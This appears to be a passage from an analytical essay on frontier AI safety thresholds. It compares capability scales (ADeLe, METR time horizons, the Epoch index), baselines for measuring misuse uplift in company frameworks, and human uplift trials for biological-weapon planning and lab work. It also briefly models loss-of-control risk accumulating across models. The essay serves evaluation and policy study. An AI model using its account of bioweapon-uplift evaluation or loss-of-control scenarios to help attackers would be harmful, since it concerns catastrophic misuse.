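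Romero and colleagues also report results without extrapolation, using the subgroup's own success rate as the estimate. On ICAR, this gives an average error of 6.8 points, which the language models roughly halved. On TIMSS, the more international of the two tests, the subgroup's rate has a correlation of about 0.83 with the true rate, which is better than the language models achieved. That is worrying for a method meant to produce estimates for the whole world, where no full sample exists to check them against.

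Errors also matter more for rare abilities, because the scale is logarithmic. Overestimating the share of people who can answer a question by three percentage points moves the question from level 0.30 to 0.28 if the true share is 50%, but from 1.7 to 1.3 if it is 2%. The kinds of specialist skills that worry biosecurity researchers are rarer still, and school tests contain few questions that only one person in 10,000 could answer.

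The recalibration suggests that moving up one ADeLe level does not add the same difficulty on every rubric. Each extra level is estimated to make success about 32 times rarer for volume (the length of the work) and 17 times rarer for attention, but only about 5 times rarer for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, an extra level makes hardly any difference. Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale well calibrated, but the difference between 5 and the assumed 10 compounds over several levels. Going up three levels would make success about 130 times rarer, whereas the original rule implied 1,000 times.

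Their main finding about AI is that, when the scales are in common units, current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This fits the results on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a threshold based on a model's average ability could miss the area where it is strongest.

This scale is explicitly based on human comparison, since each level is a share of humanity. Its advantage over an ordinary human baseline is that a laboratory can't choose a convenient comparison group. The share could still change as education spreads, so a policy would have to fix the population at a stated date.

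### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in hours of human work. It has a collection of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on them. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and β is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

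The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Suppose h is 5 hours and β is 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the log-odds must be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 halvings shorter than 5 hours, which is about 1 hour. Other rates give very different horizons for the same model:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 63 hours |
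| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 1.5 minutes |

A threshold in hours therefore means little until someone fixes the success rate. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a proposal from the AI security company Irregular, suggests choosing the rate beforehand and gives 10% as an example. A 10% rate seems reasonable for an attacker who can try many times without being noticed. An attacker whose first failure would alert the defenders needs a much higher rate, and the model's time horizon at that rate would be much shorter.

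*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

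METR can locate the 50% point only if it has enough tasks that the model often fails. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a collection each take people 16 hours, and the slope is again 0.6. If a model passes six of them, the curve puts its horizon at 26 hours. If it passes seven, the horizon is 43 hours, and if it passes eight, 79 hours. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, not just the longest, but short tasks that a model nearly always completes add little information about where the 50% point is.

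They can distort the answer, though. In the forum essay's example, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed lowers its horizon by about 25%, even though its record has improved. This happens because a single curve has to fit both the short tasks and the long ones. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

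The hours a task takes also depend on who does it. On tasks from maintaining METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it recruited for its timings. If the engineers had set the times for all the tasks, a 5-hour horizon would have been a 30-minute horizon. METR can keep its published times fixed so that later models are comparable with earlier ones. But a policy that set its own limit at "40 hours of expert work" would have to choose the experts, just as it would for an ordinary human baseline.

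Measuring ability in units of time doesn't necessarily put it on a ratio scale, even though time itself has a true zero and meaningful multiples. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew by 426 minutes, which is more than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. The essay argues that it would be absurd to count one new version as more progress than the entire earlier history of computing. Counted in doublings, the same release added 1.3, compared with 8.2 between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. The essay argues for something closer to counting doublings, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. It acknowledges that hours may be the right unit for anyone who cares about how much work a model can take over.

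The choice matters for safety margins. A company that promised to act at half the dangerous horizon would be leaving a margin of one doubling, though half would seem like plenty of room. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than one doubling.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No people appear in the unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers at the same time. Epoch treats each benchmark as if it were a single question:

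score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, if scores from other models link their benchmarks.

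The zero is arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when Epoch set the scale one way and 150 when Epoch set it another, so calling one model "twice as capable" as another on this index is meaningless. The intervals are also open to dispute because they depend on the shape of the curve. On the logistic curve, the gap between scores of 50% and 88% is twice as large as the gap between 27% and 50%. On the complementary log-log curve, an asymmetric alternative that statisticians also use, it is only about 1.4 times as large. According to the forum essay, this is a fairly minor problem because a different curve would leave the broad picture of progress intact.

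The essay's larger concern is the benchmarks. Benchmark designers aim to separate the leading models of the day, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, which could account for part of the apparent acceleration. METR's time horizon also shows an acceleration in 2024, but it combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the longer ones may also separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures share a flaw and don't confirm each other. The essay presents this explanation as consistent with the data but not demonstrated.

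Another drawback of item response theory for thresholds is that its results change when new models enter the pool, whereas ADeLe uses only the answers of the model under test, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A company that wanted to act at a score of, say, 160 would need Epoch to keep the difficulty and slope of its benchmarks fixed. Otherwise, an old model could reach that score without changing.

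Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have tried to put people back in. They worked with the "Rosetta Stone" framework, the method behind the index, and entered groups of people as if they were models, using human scores from published studies. Ranked from the top, with two models for comparison (GPT-5 was the strongest in their data), the groups came out as follows:

| Score | Who or what |
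|---|---|
| 4.53 | Top performers |
| 2.97 | Experts answering as a committee |
| 2.81 | GPT-5 |
| 2.54 | Single experts in the field, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1.54 | Skilled generalists |
| 0.55 | Average people |

The groups rank in the expected order, but most have only two to four scores. The "top performer" level is based on the best player's score on a benchmark called GeoBench and the 90% that a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored on a mathematics test. That 90% covered questions of all difficulties, but the Policy Lab entered it as a score on the hardest level alone. The skilled generalists' score on the same test comes from one doctoral student in computer science. The Policy Lab extrapolates in a straight line to predict that models will reach the top performers' level by October 2027. This method makes sense only if equal distances on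 the scale represent equal differences in capability.

The order also depends on which benchmarks the scale includes. The Policy Lab left out 8 of 38, mostly tests of common sense that people find easy and models have found hard. When it put them back, the average human rose above the domain experts. Average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which the scale counts as difficult because models struggled with them, while the experts had lost marks on hard scientific tests. The Policy Lab suspects that missing data explain much of this. When it filled the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human still ranked too high. A scale built from the strengths and weaknesses of language models may not be good for ranking people.

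### Where would the dangerous level go?

Even a perfect scale would not show where danger begins. Irregular treats this as a separate job, called threat modelling, in which specialists work out what an attack requires. There is usually more than one way to carry out an attack, each needing a different combination of abilities. In Irregular's example, a model that can only write deceptive emails poses no threat of autonomously attacking large company networks. If it can also exploit software weaknesses and move between machines, even at a basic level, the risk is far greater.

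ADeLe is well suited to combinations like these because it gives each model a profile of abilities rather than a single number. Specialists could grade each step of an attack with the rubrics and check whether the model's abilities match the demands. But the current rubrics are too coarse for this. One rubric for the natural sciences covers everything from astronomy to virology, and all of them deal only with text. They also stop at "5+", where the rarest and most dangerous knowledge would probably fall and where the scale can't yet distinguish between models. Zhou and colleagues had very few good questions at that level, and they propose adding a second rubric for levels 5 to 10.

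A dangerous level is easiest to imagine on the time horizon, at least for cyberattacks. If the longest step that an attacker can't supervise takes a skilled person 20 hours, then 20 hours at a suitable success rate is a natural threshold. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, though they are tidier than attacking a real, defended network. The horizon would be a poor guide to biological weapons, because it measures how long tasks take people and not how much knowledge they require. A virologist may need only a few minutes to answer a question about a failed experiment, yet virologists get most such questions wrong.

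No score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is an obvious place to set a threshold. Two models with the same score can have quite different strengths, and a score of 160 doesn't correspond to any particular thing a model can do. A company could look up the scores of models that had shown a dangerous ability in direct tests and treat any model with a similar score as suspect. The index would then be an easy way to decide which models to test more closely, much like the amount of computation used in training, but the company would still need direct tests to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold.

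## From what starting point should uplift be measured?

To measure uplift, an evaluator has to decide what people would have without the model. An attacker who can't use a developer's newest model still has textbooks, search engines, the developer's previous model, its competitors' products and anything free to download. The more of these the evaluator includes in the starting point, the less the new model seems to add.

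Uplift can be measured from four main starting points: a world with no AI assistance, the technology of a named year, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. In the earlier example, novices completed 30% of a set of tasks with a new model. The table adds invented figures for the tools of 2023 and a competitor's model, along with an assumed rule that the developer must act if uplift exceeds 10 percentage points.

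| Starting point | Success without the new model | Uplift | Must the developer act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 20 points | Yes |
| Tools of 2023 | 14% | 16 points | Yes |
| Developer's previous model | 25% | 5 points | No |
| Competitor's model | 32% | −2 points | No |

The first two rows use pre-AI baselines and the last two use post-AI baselines. A 2023 baseline is only loosely "pre-AI", because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Its advantage is that it stays fixed, whereas a post-AI baseline rises each time someone releases a stronger model.

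### Starting points in company policies

OpenAI measures uplift for biological and chemical weapons from a fixed date. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower of two thresholds if it gives novices meaningful help relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Because the baseline is fixed, improvements in other companies' models don't reduce the uplift that OpenAI has to count. The same wording appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which was written to meet Californian and European rules.

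OpenAI is less consistent elsewhere. For AI research, it compares its researchers' output with a 2024 baseline. For cyberattacks, it asks whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks" but gives no date. The 2026 document puts a model in the lowest tier for biological and chemical threats if it offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", which is also undated. A model that adds little to today's search engines but a great deal to the tools of 2021 would fit both the lowest tier and the one above it.

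Anthropic also chose a fixed year. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account.

Meta's February 2025 framework has a moving baseline. It sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies' models could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, then on a literal reading neither would reach the threshold, because the terrorist could use the other. Yet the world would be more dangerous than it was before either model existed.

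Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable. A threshold based on what would have happened without one model has no such remedy.

OpenAI and Meta both require a risk to be "net new", but they define the term differently. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if people couldn't bring it about with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without using frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta includes other frontier models among the existing tools. A capability that several companies' models already share could therefore be net new for OpenAI but not for Meta.

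Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the same month as Meta. Microsoft considers uplift over available tools, including "currently available open-weights models", so its baseline is post-AI. Amazon looks for material uplift beyond public research or "existing tools, such as internet search". It is unclear whether "existing tools" include other companies' models. If they do, Amazon's baseline, like Microsoft's, rises with each release.

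### When a competitor is less careful

Competitors can also affect how strong a company's safeguards need to be after its model crosses a threshold. Some policies allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model without much protection.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the condition, so that it might relax its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be "small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government to regulate. The clause was still in the May 2025 version, but Anthropic has since rewritten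 the policy, so it may not reflect the company's present commitments.

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable ones, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, and it promises to remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share evidence of this. If two companies had the same clause, that promise would prevent them from weakening their safeguards in turn, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But the promise would require very little if the other developer had almost no safeguards.

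A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the clause because a public announcement is better than a quiet retreat, though its author doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective. The conditions may also matter less than they appear to. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists the baseline risk from other companies' deployments among the factors its safety advisers weigh whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient, without repeating the requirement to announce an adjustment.

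Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version dropped that sentence but still allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score on risk tolerance because the new version let the company justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with competitors' models.

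OpenAI's clause may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

### How small steps add up

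In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen warn that, with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep".

In an invented example, an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, and each new model raises that chance by 20% of its previous value. The developer must act if a model raises it by more than 25% over the last model. No model reaches that limit, but after four models the attacker's chance has more than doubled.

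| Release | Attacker's chance | Increase over last model | Multiple of pre-AI chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% | 20% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44% | 20% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.73% | 20% | 1.73 |
| 4 | 2.07% | 20% | 2.07 |
| 5 | 2.49% | 20% | 2.49 |
| 6 | 2.99% | 20% | 2.99 |
| 7 | 3.58% | 20% | 3.58 |
| 8 | 4.30% | 20% | 4.30 |

No release exceeds the limit, but after eight releases the attacker's chance of success is 4.3 times what it was before AI. If the limit were instead twice the pre-AI chance, the developer would have to act at the fourth release.

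A limit on each release also becomes looser as releases become more frequent. With two releases a year, a 25% limit allows the attacker's chance of success to grow by 56% a year. With six, it allows that chance almost to quadruple. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models "more often than ever". A developer could also deliberately avoid the limit. If its next model would increase the chance by 44%, it could release an intermediate version first, so that each release increased the chance by less than 25%.

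The problem is harder to see when several companies share the steps. If four companies made two releases each, each could truthfully say that its own models had multiplied the attacker's chance by only 1.44. To see the total increase, someone would have to combine the effects of all the companies' releases, and no company is responsible for doing that.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This would help a little here. The first release adds 0.2 percentage points to the attacker's chance and the eighth adds 0.7, so the seventh would be the first to exceed a limit of 0.5 points per release. But if each model added 0.4 points, none would reach that limit, and after eight of them the attacker's chance would be 4.2%.

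The example assumes that attackers' chances keep rising with each model, but they may level off, since an attacker with perfect advice still needs materials and a laboratory. If they level off at 1.5%, a moving baseline does little harm. But the limit on each release permits every increase in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the chances will level off or keep rising.

The developer's own previous model is an especially weak starting point, since the developer chose to release it. Raman and colleagues single out open-weight models, which the developer can't withdraw once people have downloaded them, and call it a "slippery slope" to judge such a release by what it adds to the same company's last one.

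### The case for comparing with today's models

Despite these dangers, a post-AI baseline helps a developer judge what will change if it releases a model. If an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back a second one may inconvenience thousands of legitimate users while hardly hindering an attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for open models. It recommends comparing each release with existing tools and proprietary models, and saving the most intensive testing for releases that go beyond the best closed models. It also notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

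Uplift has to be measured against what attackers can use. A proprietary model may be just as capable as a new open one, but its developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone who downloads the open model can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. Treating the two models as equivalent when measuring uplift would therefore understate the effect of the release.

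Fixed baselines have their own drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers if others carry on with fewer safeguards, and that dangers also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time. To measure uplift over 2021 tools, an evaluator needs people who work as if it were 2021, but search engines now offer AI-written answers and many people have learned things from chatbots. Once every leading model has crossed a fixed limit, evaluators can't use it to tell which new model is most dangerous.

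Another common argument for marginal risk is that total risk is too hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating their probability, and Williams and colleagues agree that differences are usually easier to measure. But uplift over 2021 is also a difference, so this argument is not a reason to measure from today's models. For some dangers, the older starting point is even easier to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* can use decades of incident reports to describe attacks without language models, while reports involving this year's models have had little time to accumulate.

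Developers can use both a fixed and a moving baseline. The fixed baseline can determine when stronger safeguards are due, because uplift measured from it includes everything AI has added. The moving one can help developers decide which safeguards are worth having, since some achieve little if attackers can go elsewhere. At a minimum, developers should state which baseline they are using, as Alaga and Chen recommend after finding that safety policies were inconsistent about it. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which requires someone to track that total.

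### Does a rival's unsafe model make yours harmless?

Suppose a competitor has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for another company to lower its safeguards to the same level without increasing the risk of misuse. They present the list as incomplete.

Attackers may not know about the competitor's model, especially if nobody has published what it can do. They may instead try a better-known product whose safeguards would stop them.

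Switching must also be easy. Running a large open model takes expensive hardware and some skill, even though downloading it may be free. An attacker who already uses one company's chatbot might give up before getting a rival's model to work.

The two models must also be no more useful together than separately. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and the other model's rates are reversed. Either model alone completes the attack 8% of the time. An attacker who uses each model for the step it is better at succeeds 64% of the time. Although the models are equally capable on average, removing the second model's safeguards makes the attack eight times as likely to succeed.

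Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The same conditions apply to any post-AI baseline for misuse. An existing model reduces the uplift from a new one only to the extent that attackers know about the existing model and can use it, and the calculation is wrong if they would use both models together.

The argument fails more simply for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. If one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm from bad medical advice, a chatbot with poor safeguards and 10 million users harms 100 people. If a competitor with 50 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, its chatbot harms another 500. Total harm is then six times as high, even though the second product is no worse than the first.

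The risk of losing control of an AI system also accumulates across models. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and note that a second model could double the probability. Ten independent models would raise it to nearly 10%. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar point about laboratories that alter viruses, each with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic. The analogy fits accidents and loss of control, where every extra laboratory or model adds a chance of disaster, but it fits misuse less well, because a terrorist who already has a capable enough model may gain nothing from another.

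Even where all three conditions hold, a company would struggle to show that they do. It has to judge a competitor's model largely from public documents, which may describe different tests or exaggerate the results, and some of the competitor's safeguards may not be visible from outside. Williams and colleagues point out that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that can't be sure about its own model should be cautious about claiming that a competitor's is equally dangerous and worse protected.

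Companies are likely to err by judging their rivals' safeguards to be worse than they are, since safeguards cost money and that conclusion lets a company spend less on its own. The least careful developer can then set the standard for everyone. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting models that competitors have yet to release, because each company may behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will. Anthropic's 2025 clause partly did this by including developers who were merely "on track" to pass a threshold.

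### The EU's reference models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows some comparisons with other models. Williams and colleagues read its security commitment, which covers protecting a model from theft, as permitting comparisons with open models. That seems reasonable, since there is little point in protecting a model from theft when anyone can download a better one. They find it less clear whether a company may also use competitors' models to justify weaker protection against other harms.

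Under a separate rule in the code, a company can skip some work, including independent external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full risk assessment with acceptable results. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can also serve as the reference if there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must know the reference model well, which usually means it is the company's own model or one whose parameters the company can inspect. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or differ in other ways that could add risk.

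This rule uses a post-AI baseline, but it is much safer than a limit on how much each release may add. A competitor's reckless release doesn't qualify as a reference merely because it exists. None of the eight releases in the example would qualify as similarly safe to the one before, because each makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed. If measurement error hid a 2% increase each time, and each model became the reference for the next, eight releases would increase an attacker's chance of success by 17%, compared with 330% in the example. The rule's weakness is that it relies on benchmarks, and a model can become more dangerous in ways they don't measure.

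## How much uplift is enough, and how is it tested?

Once evaluators have chosen a starting point, they can measure uplift by running a trial. They recruit similar people and randomly assign each one to work with or without the model. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results without knowing which group produced them. Random assignment keeps the groups from differing systematically in anything but access to the model. If people could choose their group, those keenest on AI might also be the best researchers, and evaluators would mistake their skill for uplift from the model.

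The control group works without the model but usually has internet access. Anthropic reasons that a model's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. Such trials are much slower than benchmarks, but benchmarks don't test how people use the model. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that misuse tests are essentially tests of a human and an AI working as a team, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Testing the AI alone could also overestimate the risk, because people may not know what to ask or may not recognise a good answer.

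### A tripling of 1% or a doubling of 40%

Evaluators can express the result in three ways. The ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. The difference is one rate minus the other, in percentage points. The absolute success rate is simply the share of people who succeed with the model, however well the control group did. In two invented trials, these measures disagree:

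| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 1% | 40% |
| Success with the model | 3% | 80% |
| Ratio | 3 | 2 |
| Difference | 2 points | 40 points |
| Crosses "three times as likely"? | Yes | No |
| Crosses "half succeed"? | No | Yes |

Trial B could never cross the first cutoff, because even if everyone with the model succeeded, the ratio would be only 2.5. The easier a task is without the model, the harder it is to reach a given ratio. The second cutoff can be crossed even when the model adds almost nothing. For example, if 55% of people succeed without the model and 56% succeed with it, the result crosses the cutoff because more than half succeed.

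The difference in success rates with and without the model seems closest to what matters when rates in the trial resemble those in the real world. If 100 people attempt each task, the model adds two successes in trial A and 40 in trial B. But trial rates seldom resemble real ones. Trials simplify the task, so a 40% success rate in a trial might correspond to a real one of 1 in 10,000. A gain of 40 points would then not apply outside the trial, but a doubling might, raising the real rate to 2 in 10,000. That is a good reason to use ratios, though it assumes that the model helps just as much with the parts of the task that the trial leaves out.

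Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure, partly because it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different units. If nobody in the control group succeeds, even one success in the group using the model makes the ratio infinite. They would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, though, it could easily be a false alarm. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of ten has about a 60% chance of including none of them.

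### Anthropic's planning trial

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic calls the trial "controlled" but doesn't mention random assignment in its description.

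| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had derived two limits from its threat analysis. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the lower limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that limit to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

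That caution was justified because the groups were so small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio would run from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

For the upper limit, Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. The alternative version of the limit would require 105% if "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores. No model could have reached either version in this trial unless the rubric allowed scores above 100%. The lower limit corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above Opus 4's. Ho and Berg also complain that readers can't tell where the limits came from or what the rubric rewarded, although they think Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions.

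The ratio also changes with the rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's original figure for an earlier planning trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 2.1. Anthropic later reported an uplift of 1.53 for that model under Deloitte's updated rubric. A company with a limit of 2 would have had to act on the first figure but not the second.

A higher score does not necessarily mean a workable plan, either. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors. If any one of those errors would have ruined a plan, the success rate was zero in all three groups, even though people with Opus 4 came much closer to a workable plan than people without it. A ratio of 2.53 between rubric scores therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4 makes an attacker 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

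### A near miss with experts

Anthropic ran a harder trial for more capable models, reported in its *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5. People with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte again designed the rubric, which listed 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic registered beforehand that it would treat the result as an important signal if the ratio exceeded 2 or if people with the model averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

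| Model | Average score with model | Ratio to its control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Limit | | above 2 | below 4.5 |

The ratio limit depends on how well people do without the model, while the limit on critical failures is fixed. Both groups had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial. Dividing each score by its ratio gives a control group average of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial, which lowered the highest possible ratio from 3.7 to 2.9. The extra time therefore made the ratio limit harder to reach, but it also gave people with the model more opportunity to find and correct critical failures.

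The obvious objection is that Opus 4.5's ratio was too close to the limit for anyone to be confident it was below it. If the control group had scored half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have reached 2. No trial of this kind is precise enough to detect such a small difference. Anthropic admits its conclusion is "less clear" than it would like, partly because it has limited understanding of the state weapons programmes this threshold concerns.

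Anthropic calls the limits "highly conservative" because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. But a group averaging 4.5 critical failures could still include people who made none. If half the group made nine each and the other half made none, half the protocols might work. Reporting the share of participants with no critical failures would show whether this had happened.

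Later models seem to have come closer to the fixed limit. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for people using it. That is below the 4.5 limit from the Opus 4.5 trial, if both trials used the same rubric. The summary also gives 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is worse than the 5.8 for Opus 4.5. Either Opus 4.6 was less helpful or the trials differed in ways that make their results hard to compare.

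### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Participants in these trials only had to write, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people carry out laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts between June and August 2025.

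Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. Both groups had the same five tasks, which together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants could choose which tasks to attempt, but some tasks required completing earlier ones first. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

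The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is no evidence of uplift, but only weak evidence against it. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

The tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, while specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

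Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. For the core sequence of three tasks, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, well below the 2.9 obtained by multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks.

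There were other signs of modest help. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Whether these results cross a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. The interval for a typical task lies entirely below Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5, so uplift that large looks unlikely for these models in this setting. The interval includes 2, so the trial doesn't show whether the models doubled the chance of success. Results on the core sequence fell far short of a threshold requiring half of participants to succeed, but in cell culture both groups crossed it, including the people who had no model.

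### What the laboratory trial can say about newer models

Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Current models score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to *Section 2*, Claude Mythos Preview scores 57%, compared with o3's 44%. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

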